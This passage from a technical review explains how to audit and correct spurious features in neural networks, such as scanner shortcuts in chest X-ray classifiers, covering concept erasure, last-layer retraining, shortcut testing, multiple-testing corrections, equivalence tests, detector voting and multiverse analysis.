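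Here θ is the classifier's weights, and wⱼ is the direction of the j-th unwanted unit. The penalty pushes the classifier towards weights at right angles to all these directions. As with projection, a target direction that overlaps with an unwanted unit gets weaker.

In Wu and colleagues' method, a language model identifies unwanted units from the texts that activate them, so no nuisance labels are needed. Compared with a classifier without any regularisation, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) rose from 40.8 to 50.4 for detecting toxic messages and from 61.9 to 68.2 for diagnosing a disease from a conversation. Accuracy at predicting which chatbot answer people prefer rose from 67.3% to 72.4%. Some of this improvement would have come from any good regularisation, since the best ordinary method reached F1 scores of 44.8 and 65.2 and an accuracy of 71.5%. The diagnosis scores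 also varied by about 6 points between runs, so the gain on toxic messages is the most convincing. Better scores on new data are only indirect evidence that the classifier stopped using the unwanted features.

**Splitting by range.** *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan et al., 2025) keeps the original neurons and divides up their values. The method computes a neuron's average and standard deviation on texts about one topic, then sets the neuron to zero only when its value is within 2.5 standard deviations of that average. In GPT-2, an older language model, erasing one of 14 topics this way lowered accuracy by 78 percentage points on that topic and 1.5 on the others. Zeroing the whole neurons lowered it by 81 points on that topic and 15 on the others. The method did much more damage to other topics in a Llama model, where it lowered accuracy on them by 66 points, compared with 91 for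 zeroing whole neurons.

These topics are mutually exclusive, but a scanner trace and fluid can appear on the same film. If a neuron equals T + 0.5N, where T and N are independent and each is 0 or 1, then on films with N = 1 its average is 1 and its standard deviation is 0.5, so the range runs from −0.25 to 2.25. That range covers every value the neuron can take, so the method would delete the whole neuron.

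### Testing the new parts

A successful split produces new features, each with its own values of a and b, and a new network that receives altered activations. The original feature is still mixed, so the verdict on it does not change. An SAE unit may correlate weakly with the scanner because two effects cancel, or it may carry both concepts because of feature hedging. The SAE also reconstructs activations imperfectly, so some information about the scanner or the disease is lost. The auditor therefore has to repeat the independence tests on the new features, with films that were not used to fit the edit, and measure again how much the output relies on the scanner.

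The choice of test matters here because an edit can succeed by design on the measure it optimised. A linear probe for the scanner will fail on the data used to fit LEACE, whatever else is left in the layer. Kumar and colleagues suggest measuring accuracy on the minority groups, where target and nuisance disagree, and comparing it with that of a classifier known not to use the nuisance:

spuriousness = |1 − minority accuracy / clean classifier's minority accuracy|

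On Waterbirds, when the clean classifier is one trained on balanced data, the ordinary network scores about 0.17 and the network edited with LEACE scores about 0.03. LEACE nearly solved the problem by this measure, but the edited network misclassified 39% of one majority group. An auditor should therefore check an edited network on all four groups.

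## When to keep or reweight a mixed feature

Removing the nuisance part of a feature only makes sense if the network works better without it. Sometimes the task requires the feature, or removal helps some groups at the expense of others. The alternative is to keep the feature and change its weight in the last layer.

### Erasing a feature that the task needs

Joshi and colleagues, who applied the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency to spurious features, compared removing an irrelevant cue with removing a necessary one in natural language inference. The irrelevant cue was a "!!" they added mostly to examples labelled "neutral". The necessary cue was word overlap between the two sentences. "The actor paid the doctor" follows from "the doctor was paid by the actor", but replacing "actor" with "teacher" in one of the sentences lowers the overlap and breaks the inference.

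They first balanced the training data so that neither cue predicted the label. They then erased each cue with INLP, the repeated projection method, and measured how well a new linear classifier could do the task. Erasing punctuation barely affected accuracy. Erasing word overlap took about 300 rounds and caused a large drop in accuracy on minority examples, such as high-overlap pairs where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first.

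Joshi and colleagues explain that overlap affects the label only in combination with other features, so erasing overlap also destroys those combinations. A correlation between cue and label can't explain the drop, because they had removed that correlation. Some of the drop may come from projecting out so many directions.

Balancing the data without erasing anything was safer, but it didn't make accuracy equal across groups. Models trained only on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, even though overlap had not predicted the label in training. The two groups require different skills, since high-overlap pairs often depend on recognizing synonyms, such as "whole week" and "entire week", while low-overlap pairs may require knowing that northern Canada is cold. Models trained with or without the punctuation did about equally well on both groups.

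Balancing also left word overlap about as easy to extract from the activations (a score of 3.6, compared with 3.5 before), while the score for punctuation fell from 47.6 to 10.2. If a probe can still find a necessary cue after balancing, that doesn't mean the balancing failed.

### Who gains and who loses from removal

A single feature can be legitimate for one class and spurious for another. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the earlier study of ImageNet neurons to all 1,000 classes. Crowd workers judged one neuron, which probably responds to mountains, to be spurious for Alpine ibexes, marmots and skis but core for mountains, valleys and volcanoes. Deleting this neuron would harm classification of mountains, valleys and volcanoes, but one could reduce its last-layer weight for ibexes alone.

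They also compared images that a network wrongly assigned to a class with images that it correctly assigned to the same class. This was possible for 324 classes with both core and spurious neurons. In 84 of them, the wrongly assigned images activated the spurious neurons more and the core neurons less, which suggests that the spurious neurons caused the errors. For example, the network classified a fireboat as an airship, apparently because of a cloudy sky. In 17 classes the pattern was reversed, so the spurious neurons probably helped. For instance, a flame can help identify a matchstick that is mostly outside the picture. The comparison was inconclusive for the other 223 classes. The spurious neurons therefore seemed to do harm in more classes than they helped, although this analysis did not test the effect of removing them.

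Core risk minimization deletes no features. In some training images, it adds noise to everything except the object, so that the network learns to classify the object without its surroundings. Combined with a penalty on sensitivity to the surroundings, this raised accuracy on images with noisy surroundings from 52.0% to 63.9%, and accuracy on ordinary images from 74.4% to 75.0%. Accuracy with noise on the object fell from 12.1% to 9.0%, so the network did not just become more tolerant of noise. The method would do little about scanner texture, which covers the lungs as well as the background.

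Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that removal can reduce accuracy even if the spurious feature adds no information. Suppose the target is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, s = 1 and y = 2. Training tends to choose the smallest weights that fit the data:

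- **Without s**, the model puts a weight of 2 on z₁ and predicts 2z₁.
- **With s**, it puts a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, because 1² + 1² is less than 2². It therefore predicts z₁ + s = 2z₁ + αz₂.

The training example contains no information about z₂, whose true weight is 2. The model without s gives it a weight of 0, and the model with s gives it α. Removing s therefore makes predictions worse if α is between 0 and 4 and better outside that range. Khani and Liang prove that balancing the data so that s and y are unrelated doesn't guarantee that removing s will help. In their experiments, the difference shrank as the training set grew.

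They also trained networks on 1,000 photographs of celebrities to predict whether the person was wearing lipstick. One network received an additional input for whether the person was wearing earrings.

| Group | Share of photographs | Accuracy with earrings input | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
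| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the input lowered performance by only one percentage point overall, but by 11 points for people wearing both, while performance for people wearing only earrings rose by 26 points. Both networks still received photographs in which any earrings were visible, so removing all information about earrings could have a different effect.

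Removing one nuisance can also increase reliance on another. When Khani and Liang gave the network whichever earrings value made its prediction worse for each photograph, its accuracy was 68.5% with an input for hair colour and 66.7% without one. The difference is small, but an auditor who removes the scanner signal should check whether the network now relies more on another nuisance, such as view position.

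### When the correlation changes

The lipstick results also support removing the earrings input. Lipstick and earrings were both present or both absent for 68% of people. The network with the input was 5.1 percentage points more accurate than the network without it for these people, but 7.7 points less accurate for everyone else. If the 68% share fell below about 60%, the network without the input would be more accurate overall. In the worst case, where every photograph came with the less helpful earrings value, accuracy would fall from 83.5% to 66.7% for the network with the input and stay at 82.5% for the network without it.

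A test on data like the training set will not reveal this risk. When Brown and colleagues widened the age gap between patients with and without an effusion, the AUC rose from 0.882 to 0.901, even though the networks became much less fair.

With enough unlabelled data, a model may be able to keep the accuracy a mixed feature provides without depending on that feature. Khani and Liang used the network with the earrings input to label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a new network on these labels without that input. The new network reached 83.2% accuracy, close to the original's.

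### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, keep all the features and change only their weights. They call this deep feature reweighting (DFR):

1. Train the network on the full, biased dataset in the usual way.
2. Take held-out examples labelled for both target and nuisance. Keep all of the smallest group and randomly reduce the others to the same size.
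3. Discard the last layer, freeze the rest of the network, and fit a new last layer to the balanced examples by logistic regression. A penalty sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with ten random selections and average the weights.

To see what this does to a mixed feature, suppose a layer contains z = 0.6T + 0.4N + noise and a second feature that equals the scanner, N. T and N are each +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the scanner matches the diagnosis on 90% of films, the best last layer is

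4.8z + 0.28N

On balanced films it is

4.8z − 1.92N = 4.8 × (0.6T + noise)

The scanner feature now cancels the scanner part of the mixed feature. This would be impossible if an auditor had deleted the scanner feature as spurious.

DFR works only if the network has learned the target features in the first place. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, with 95% of training birds on their usual background. The network correctly classified 73.8% of the worst group, but 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. Training on balanced data gave 94.7% on the grey images, so the biased network had learned to recognise the birds almost as well. They then tested DFR on four datasets:

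| Dataset | Worst group, original and retrained | Average, original and retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9%, 92.9% | 98.1%, 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9%, 88.3% | 95.3%, 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9%, 74.7% | 82.8%, 82.1% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 55.6%, 70.1% | 92.1%, 87.2% |

Average accuracy weights each group by its share of the training data, so it falls when the network stops using a correlation that holds in that data. DFR's worst-group accuracy was within about three percentage points of that of Group DRO, which trains the whole network to do well on its worst group and needs nuisance labels for all the training data.

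Later work has narrowed the claim that retraining the last layer is sufficient. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied DFR to skin images in which coloured patches appeared only with benign growths. They pasted patches onto some malignant images to create the missing group.

| Group | Original | Retrained |
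|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The retrained network missed fewer cancers but raised about four times as many false alarms on benign growths without a patch. Pasting a patch onto a malignant growth had hardly affected the original network, so the improvement may come largely from having equal numbers of benign and malignant images in the retraining set. The retrained network was also more accurate on images with patches than on images without them, perhaps because it could distinguish pasted patches from real ones.

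Le and colleagues found that DFR set 96% of the weights to zero but kept some mixed neurons. One of these responded to the growth when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. Le and colleagues take this as a sign that the network's reasoning may still be flawed. They may be right, but the example above shows that a network can use a mixed feature and still have an output that doesn't depend on the nuisance.

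Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why some researchers had found that retraining the last layer helped even without balancing the groups. They varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately for the original training and the retraining. Retraining substantially helped the worst group only when the retraining data was better balanced than the original training data. Variants that appeared to need no nuisance labels had improved the balance indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples that the original network got wrong. The benefit therefore comes mainly from the choice of data, and retraining one layer takes little compute.

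A target feature may also disappear before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore retrained a classifier on features selected from all layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

The main practical obstacle is the shortage of examples. The Spanish X-ray collection has at most 29 training films with pneumothorax from Imaging Dynamics machines, so a balanced set would contain at most 116 films to fit 1,024 weights. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared DFR with four other methods using similarly little data and very small minority groups. Methods based on explanations of the network's decisions generally did better than DFR and Group DRO. The most consistent was counterfactual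 knowledge distillation, which edits images until the network's prediction changes. If a human expert or a second model determines that only the nuisance has changed, the method adds the edited image to the training set with its original label. This creates the missing examples, but requires realistic edits and a reliable judge. Delzer and Bender also found that the validation sets contained too few minority examples to choose settings reliably, which is a problem for any of these methods.

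### Testing whether age is a shortcut

Because age can act both biologically and as a shortcut, Brown and colleagues developed shortcut testing (ShorT) to find out whether the way a network encodes age makes it unfair:

1. **Measure how strongly the network encodes age.** They fit a linear probe for age to the second-to-last layer. Its average error should fall between that of a network trained to predict age (6.4 years for their chest X-rays) and that of always guessing the average age (13.6 years).
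2. **Measure unfairness.** They fit one curve for how the rate of correctly detected disease changes with age, and another for the rate of false alarms. The unfairness score s is the average steepness of the two curves. Over ten years, performance changes by a factor of about e^(10s), so s = 0.02 means about 22% per decade.
3. **Vary the encoding.** They add a second output that predicts age and train both outputs together. Multiplying the age output's training signal by a positive number strengthens the encoding of age, and multiplying it by a negative number weakens it. They use 25 multipliers and five random seeds, which gives 125 networks.
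4. **Compare the networks.** They measure the age encoding, unfairness and AUC of each network, exclude those with an AUC below 0.8, and compute the rank correlation between encoding and unfairness.

If networks that encode age more strongly are consistently less fair, the test indicates a shortcut. In the table, a positive correlation means stronger encoding goes with more unfairness.

| Task and attribute | Rank correlation | p | Shortcut detected? |
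|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion and age, original data (3.1-year gap) | 0.22 | 0.016 | Yes |
| Effusion and age, biased data (11.2-year gap) | 0.67 | <0.001 | Yes |
| Effusion and age, balanced data | −0.12 | 0.22 | No |
| Enlarged heart and race | 0.47 | <0.001 | Yes |
| Acne and age (18.6-year gap) | 0.18 | 0.075 | No |

The results also suggest different remedies. For enlarged hearts, some networks with a weaker encoding of race were fairer than the original and just as accurate. For effusion on the original data, weakening the encoding of age slightly improved fairness but lowered the AUC, as would be expected if age is both a biological factor and a shortcut. On the biased data, weakening it roughly halved the unfairness. Balancing the training data by age worked better, making the networks fairer than the original ones with an AUC of 0.883, compared with 0.882.

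ShorT is convincing for the biased data, where Brown and colleagues created the shortcut. The difference between effusion on the original data and acne is much less clear, since their correlations, 0.22 and 0.18, are nearly the same. The p-values also depend on the number of networks, so training more of them could make a weak correlation significant without any new patients. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the test detects a shortcut but doesn't measure its size. The test also changes a whole layer, so it can't be used to judge a single feature.

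### A decision rule

To choose between keeping, reweighting and deleting a feature, an auditor can estimate the cost of each option where the network will be used:

expected cost = sum over groups of (share of patients × error rate × cost of an error)

Each group is a combination of target and nuisance, such as effusion patients on scanner A. The error rates show how much target information each option loses. The shares reflect how the correlation is expected to change, and the costs let a missed effusion count for more than a false alarm.

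The table below gives the errors for the layer with z and N in the scanner example. Its last two columns give the overall error when the scanner matches the diagnosis on 90% of films, as in training, and on 50%.

| Option | Error when scanner matches | Error when it conflicts | Overall, 90% match | Overall, 50% match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original weights | 1.7% | 38.8% | 5.4% | 20.3% |
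| Retrain on balanced films | 11.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Delete the scanner feature | 2.3% | 34.5% | 5.5% | 18.4% |
| Delete the mixed feature | 0% | 100% | 10.0% | 50.0% |

Deleting the mixed feature is the worst choice for a new hospital because it leaves the model with only the scanner feature. At the training hospitals, this deletion looks slightly better than retraining. Deleting the scanner feature instead changes little because the mixed feature still carries the scanner signal.

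If all errors are equally harmful, the original weights are best when the scanner matches the diagnosis on more than about 89% of films, and retraining is best below about 71%. Between these values, deleting the scanner feature is best, but by less than one percentage point. Hospitals replace machines and change which patients they send to them, so an auditor can rarely count on a high match rate, and retraining is usually the safer choice. Even at the original hospitals, with a 90% match rate, retraining is best if an error on a conflicting film is more than about 3.6 times as harmful as one on a matching film, perhaps because nobody expects an effusion in a patient sent to that scanner. If there are too few conflicting films to retrain on, the auditor should collect more before deciding.

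Removing age is likely to lose more information about the target than removing the scanner, because signs of ageing on the film overlap with signs of disease. In Kim and colleagues' chest X-ray networks, erasing age reduced accuracy far more than erasing sex did. Age's correlation with effusion is also more stable than the scanner's, although the size of the age gap varies between hospitals. The most serious errors would be missed effusions in young patients.

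These inputs support keeping the age feature and retraining the last layer on films with the same age gap as patients at the hospital where the network will be used. If missed effusions in young patients are especially harmful, films of young patients with effusions should get more weight. If the doctor will combine the network's score with the patient's age, the retraining films should have no age gap, so that age doesn't count twice.

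## How thresholds change the result of an audit

An auditor's choice to keep, reweight or delete a feature depends on its verdict, and the verdict depends on a cut-off. Suppose an auditor measures a and b for 100 features, with fluid (T) and scanner (N) both coded as +1 or −1, and calculates for each one

nuisance share = |b| / (|a| + |b|)

If the shares range evenly from 0 to 1, 80 features count as spurious at a cut-off of 0.2, 50 at 0.5, and 20 at 0.8. Adding a "mixed" class doesn't help much, because its size also depends on where the boundaries are set. It contains 60 features with boundaries at 0.2 and 0.8, but only 20 with boundaries at 0.4 and 0.6.

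The result also depends on the formula. If the auditor squares a and b first, as variance-based measures do, 67, 50 and 33 features count as spurious at the same three cut-offs. Neither formula measures how strongly a feature responds, so a feature with a = b = 0.02 has the same share as one with a = b = 2.

How much the cut-off matters depends on how the shares are distributed. If 45 of 100 features had shares below 0.1 and another 45 had shares above 0.9, moving the cut-off from 0.2 to 0.8 could change at most ten verdicts. A histogram would show how the shares are distributed.

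### Significance and size

Auditors often use statistical significance as the cut-off, which makes the verdict depend on the number of films. The partial correlation r between a feature and the scanner is the correlation between their residuals after each is regressed on the diagnosis. When r is small, its test statistic is about r√n, where n is the number of films.

If the partial correlation r is 0.05, the scanner explains 0.25% of the feature's remaining variance. With 1,000 films, the test statistic is about 1.6 (p ≈ 0.11), so the auditor would not flag the feature. With 10,000 films, the statistic is about 5, and p is below one in a million. If r is 0.30, the scanner explains 36 times as much variance, but with 30 films the statistic is also about 1.6.

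### Testing many features at once

A cut-off of p = 0.05 also produces many false alarms when an auditor tests a whole layer. *Go Figure* (2025), a paper on how to present brain images, describes the best-known demonstration, in which researchers scanned a dead salmon and found apparent brain activity that disappeared when they corrected for the number of tests.

The simplest correction (Bonferroni) divides 0.05 by the number of tests. For the 1,024 neurons of DenseNet-121, the cut-off becomes 0.00005, which makes even one false alarm unlikely but misses many real responses. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged features that are false alarms. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

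k-th smallest p-value ≤ kq/m

and flags the first k features. Here q is the false discovery rate that the auditor will accept. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways.

With this procedure, whether a feature is flagged depends on the other features in the audit. Suppose q is 0.1. If the procedure flags 10 of the 1,024 neurons in one layer, the cut-off is about 0.001. If it flags 100 neurons in another layer of the same size, the cut-off is about 0.01. A neuron with p = 0.005 would therefore be flagged in the second layer but not in the first.

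Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controlled the false discovery rate in a different way. From an SAE on Pythia-70M, Enkhbayar took the 512 most active units and asked which ones help to predict whether a film review is positive. Each unit got an artificial copy, called a knockoff, that imitates its correlations with the other units but adds no information about the label. A classifier then received the units and the knockoffs together, and each unit's score was

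W = |weight of the unit| − |weight of its knockoff|

For a useless unit, the score W is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of strongly negative scores estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are false discoveries. At a target false discovery rate of q = 0.1, 129 units passed. That rate is only approximately guaranteed here, because Enkhbayar drew the knockoffs from a normal distribution, while SAE units are often exactly zero.

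A unit that passes this test predicts the label, but a spurious unit can do that too. An auditor also can't learn from the test what would happen if the unit were turned off. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that scores based only on observed activations and outputs generally don't determine the effect of turning a unit off.

The cut-off also depends on what the auditor compares a result with. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends checking whether an explanation fits a trained network better than it fits randomised ones. *PhysSAE* (2026) did this for networks that solve physics equations. It counted a concept as learned only if its score exceeded the 95th percentile of scores from untrained networks and networks trained on other equations. Comparing the score with those for shuffled concept values was too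 easy a test, and every concept passed because shuffling destroyed the values' smoothness.

In a chest X-ray network, shuffling scanner labels among patients with the same diagnosis tests whether a feature responds to the scanner at all, while comparing the feature with those from untrained networks tests whether training strengthened that response. The two tests can give different results. The race probes of Glocker and colleagues, for example, did far better than chance but only slightly better than probes on an untrained network.

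### Showing that a feature is clean

When 383 units did not pass, Enkhbayar described them as noise or spurious correlations, but failing to find a signal does not show that there is none. To call a feature clean, an auditor needs an equivalence test, like the one Klein used to find equally accurate probes.

Here, the 90% confidence interval for the feature's response must lie entirely within a margin, the largest response that would be too small to matter. The interval is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin. With a margin of ±0.1 for the partial correlation, the earlier examples give these results:

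| Films | Partial correlation | 90% interval | Significantly different from 0? | Within ±0.1? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.30 | −0.01 to 0.56 | No | No | Undecided |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | −0.002 to 0.102 | No | No | Undecided |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.034 to 0.066 | Yes | Yes | Clean |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.285 to 0.315 | Yes | No | Responds to the scanner |

A significance test alone would wrongly flag the feature in the third row and wrongly clear the one in the first. Equivalence tests need a lot of data. For a feature that doesn't respond to the scanner, an auditor needs about 860 films for an 80% chance of showing that its partial correlation is within ±0.1. Halving the margin quadruples the number of films needed.

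The margin is another cut-off, but the auditor can derive it from the effect on the diagnosis. In the second-to-last layer, switching scanners changes a feature by 2b and the log-odds of effusion by 2wb, where w is the feature's weight in the last layer. A change of 0.1 in the log-odds moves a probability of 50% by about 2.5 percentage points. If that is acceptable, a feature with a weight of 2 can have a b of up to 0.025. But a hundred features that each shift the log-odds by 0.1 in the same direction together shift it by 10, so the auditor should apply a margin to the output as well.

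### Thirteen detectors and a vote

Some auditors combine several tests and count how many raise an alarm. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit of 20 detectors that look for traces of attributes such as sex or race in a layer's activations. The paper evaluates 13 of them on synthetic activations, chest X-rays and photographs of celebrities.

The table shows how often each detector raised an alarm on synthetic data with no difference between groups. It also shows how many of seven networks each detector flagged for each attribute in CheXpert, a large chest X-ray collection.

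| Detector | What it looks for | Alarms with no group difference | CheXpert networks flagged: sex, age, race |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBAC | Clusters dominated by one group | None with 128 neurons | 7, 7, 7 |
| Probe | Whether a classifier can predict the group | None with 128 neurons | 6, 0, 0 |
| Statistical | Neurons whose values differ between groups | 40% with 128 neurons | 0, 0, 0 |
| Geometric | Directions that separate groups | None with 128 neurons, always with 256 or more | 0, 0, 0 |
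| Frequency | Task information concentrated in a few neurons | Always with 512 neurons | 7, 7, 7 |
| Bias direction | A main direction of difference between groups | Always | 7, 7, 7 |
| SIS | Whether a few neurons suffice for the prediction | Always | 7, 7, 7 |
| Demographic parity | Different rates of positive predictions | Always | 7, 7, 7 |
| Equalized odds | Different error rates | Not reported | 5, 5, 5 |
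| Intersectional | Unfairness across combinations of attributes | Not tested | 7, 7, 7 |
| GroupDRO | Poor performance in the worst group | Not reported | 0, 0, 0 |
| GCE | A minority of examples with unusual training losses | Not reported | 0, 0, 0 |
| SSA | Similar patterns when few group labels are available | Not reported | 0, 0, 0 |

Three detectors (bias direction, SIS and demographic parity) always raised an alarm on data with nothing to find. According to ShortKit-ML's *SIS (Sufficient Input Subsets)*, SIS removes neurons from a linear classifier's input for as long as the prediction stays the same, and raises an alarm if 15% or fewer of the neurons are enough to preserve it. This probably explains SIS's false alarms, because one or two neurons that favor the predicted answer are often enough to preserve a yes/no prediction, whether or not they contain any real information.

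ShortKit-ML's *Demographic Parity Detector* flags a model when its rate of positive predictions differs by at least 10 percentage points between groups. It would therefore flag even a perfect effusion classifier if effusion rates differed that much between the groups.

To prevent such false alarms, Cajas and colleagues require at least 7 of 12 votes on synthetic data, where they could not run the intersectional detector. This rule produced no false alarms and detected every group difference of 0.5 standard deviations or more, but it missed all differences of 0.2 standard deviations.

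The seven-vote rule is stricter than it sounds because four of the twelve detectors (equalized odds, GroupDRO, GCE and SSA) never raised an alarm on the synthetic data, which meant all seven votes had to come from the other eight. It is also looser than it sounds, since three of those eight always voted yes and only four of the remaining five had to agree. In a layer of 512 neurons, the geometric and frequency detectors also voted yes on empty data, so five of the seven required votes were automatic.

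No fixed number of votes is right for every layer. With 128 neurons, requiring five votes would have detected the difference of 0.2 without false alarms, since empty data got at most four votes. With 512 neurons, the same rule would have raised an alarm every time.

**Results on chest X-rays.** On CheXpert, 6 to 8 of the 13 detectors flagged sex, depending on the network. Without the three detectors that always fired on empty synthetic data, the count was 3 to 5 of 10. The number of networks that fail the audit depends heavily on the voting rule:

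| Rule | Networks flagged for sex | For age | For race |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 of 13 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| At least 7 of 13 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| At least 8 of 13 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| At least 6 of 10, without the three detectors | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first rule resembles the toolkit's default, since ShortKit-ML's *Detection Methods Overview* rates two or more warning signs as high risk. The default selection includes only HBAC, the probe and the statistical test, but when all the detectors were used, this rule flagged every empty synthetic dataset. The last rule requires roughly the same proportion of votes as 7 of 12. The celebrity photographs easily meet it, with 7 of 10 votes for each of three traits linked to sex, such as blond hair.

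Age and race received identical votes from every detector on every network. Cajas and colleagues explain that yes/no thresholds hide differences in strength, as majority votes by crowd workers also do, so they don't take the identical votes as evidence that networks encode age and race alike. Some detectors may also be unable to distinguish the attributes. ShortKit-ML's *Frequency Detector* and the basic SIS test both test for neurons that predict the task label, so they should give the same vote for any attribute of the same patients. Sex differed from age and race only in the probe's vote, so the other 12 detectors did not distinguish among the three attributes.

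The probe never flagged race. Cajas and colleagues suggest that race is less linearly encoded than sex, and warn that an audit based on linear probes could miss it. The cut-off could also explain this. Linear probes in the studies by Glocker and colleagues and Kim and colleagues recovered race with AUCs of 0.78 to 0.83, which correspond to accuracies of about 71% to 75% if the groups are equally large and the scores are normally distributed. Those accuracies are high risk by the 70% cut-off that Cajas and colleagues mention, but only medium risk by the 80% cut-off in the toolkit's documentation.

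Among 259 CheXpert patients with no finding, only one of the 13 detectors, bias direction, flagged sex. SIS and demographic parity therefore don't always flag an attribute on clinical data. Cajas and colleagues nevertheless seem to have corrected their counts by subtracting three each time. On MIMIC-CXR, a second X-ray collection, six detectors flagged sex for one network, but only two of the six were among the three excluded detectors. The corrected count for that network should be 4 of 10, but they report a range of 2 to 3 for that collection.

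False alarm rates from synthetic data are therefore only a rough guide. An auditor can measure the rates on the real data by shuffling the attribute among patients with the same diagnosis and rerunning all the detectors. A detector that raises an alarm on most shuffled copies should be left out of the vote. Cajas and colleagues acknowledge that even a reliable alarm is not evidence that the model relies on the attribute.

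### When the size of the baseline changes the verdict

Subtracting a baseline seems a natural way to avoid false alarms, but the baseline introduces choices of its own. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, found this while trying to detect whether a language model had seen a benchmark's questions during training. A probe may distinguish those questions from new ones only because the two sets differ in wording. Braun therefore trained a second classifier on nuisance features, such as text length and character patterns, and calculated for each layer

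excess separability = probe accuracy − accuracy of the nuisance classifier

Braun tested this on simulated activations from a model that had seen none of the questions, using the layer with the highest excess and a 5% significance level. The only thing that changed was the number of nuisance features:

| Nuisance features | Accuracy of the nuisance classifier | False alarms from the highest excess | False alarms from a contrast between layers |
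|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 65.2% | 3% | 2% |
| 400 | 60.9% | 53% | 0% |
| 1,200 | 57.0% | 99% | 2.5% |

A classifier with more features needs more examples to learn how to weigh them. The number of examples was fixed, so the larger baselines were less accurate and the probe's excess over them grew. For a probe with 66% accuracy, the excess would be 0.8 percentage points over the smallest baseline and 9 over the largest. An auditor who added nuisance features to be thorough would almost certainly get a false alarm.

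The contrast in the last column solves this by taking a weighted sum of the layers' accuracies, with weights that sum to zero. If probe accuracy is 66% in an early layer and 70% in a late one, the difference is 4 points whatever baseline the auditor subtracts from both. However, the contrast measures how accuracy changes with depth, not how far it exceeds the baseline.

Differences in wording can also affect some layers more than others, so Braun subtracted a second baseline, estimated from a random split of the new questions. On a model that had seen the benchmark, one test gave p = 0.0075. Repeating the split eight times showed that this baseline varied 1.31 times as much as the test statistic was assumed to vary by chance. The uncertainty was therefore about √(1 + 1.31²) = 1.65 times as large as assumed. With this correction, the p-value rose to 0.0745, and Braun's protocol gave no verdict.

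Suppose an auditor reports how much better a probe can predict the scanner from a network's activations than from patient records. Adding irrelevant fields to the records could lower the baseline accuracy and make the network look more dependent on the scanner. The auditor should fix the baseline in advance, report the two accuracies separately, and include the baseline's uncertainty in the interval for the difference.

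### Rerunning the audit under every defensible choice

A multiverse analysis repeats a study with every reasonable combination of choices and reports all the results. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) traces the method to psychology, where researchers used it for choices in preparing data. The paper extends the method to choices in evaluating a machine-learning model, to find out which ones change fairness scores.

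The mixed feature from earlier sections (a = 0.6, b = 0.4) can serve as a small example. An auditor might measure the scanner's share in four ways: from the coefficients, from their squares, by the strongest-first rule or by the Shapley rule. The last two also depend on the correlation between scanner and disease in the audit set:

| Measure | Correlation 0.30 | Correlation 0.80 | Correlation 0.94 |
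|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Squared coefficients | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Strongest first | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Shapley | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

With cut-offs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, this makes 36 audits, nine of which classify the feature as spurious. All nine use the cut-off of 0.2, at which only the strongest-first rule gives a different result. The verdict therefore depends on the cut-off and the measure, but not on which of the three audit sets the auditor uses. The 36 audits are not a random sample, so the 25% that classify the feature as spurious is not an estimate of the probability that it is spurious.

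With more choices, it becomes harder to see which ones matter. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) describes a common solution, fitting a regression that predicts the result from the choices, but warns that this can mislead if the regression fits poorly. *IPMAN* (2026) argues that current ways of reporting a multiverse make it hard to interpret individual combinations, so an auditor should also publish the full list.

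The quality of a multiverse depends on the choices it includes. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) cites a political science study with 3.6 billion combinations. A critic argued that the study exaggerated uncertainty because most of those combinations were inferior. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) recommends including only analyses that follow from causal assumptions someone is willing to defend. When it applied this principle to three existing multiverses, one finding of fragility held, one reversed, and one well-known instability came from analyses that the assumptions ruled out.

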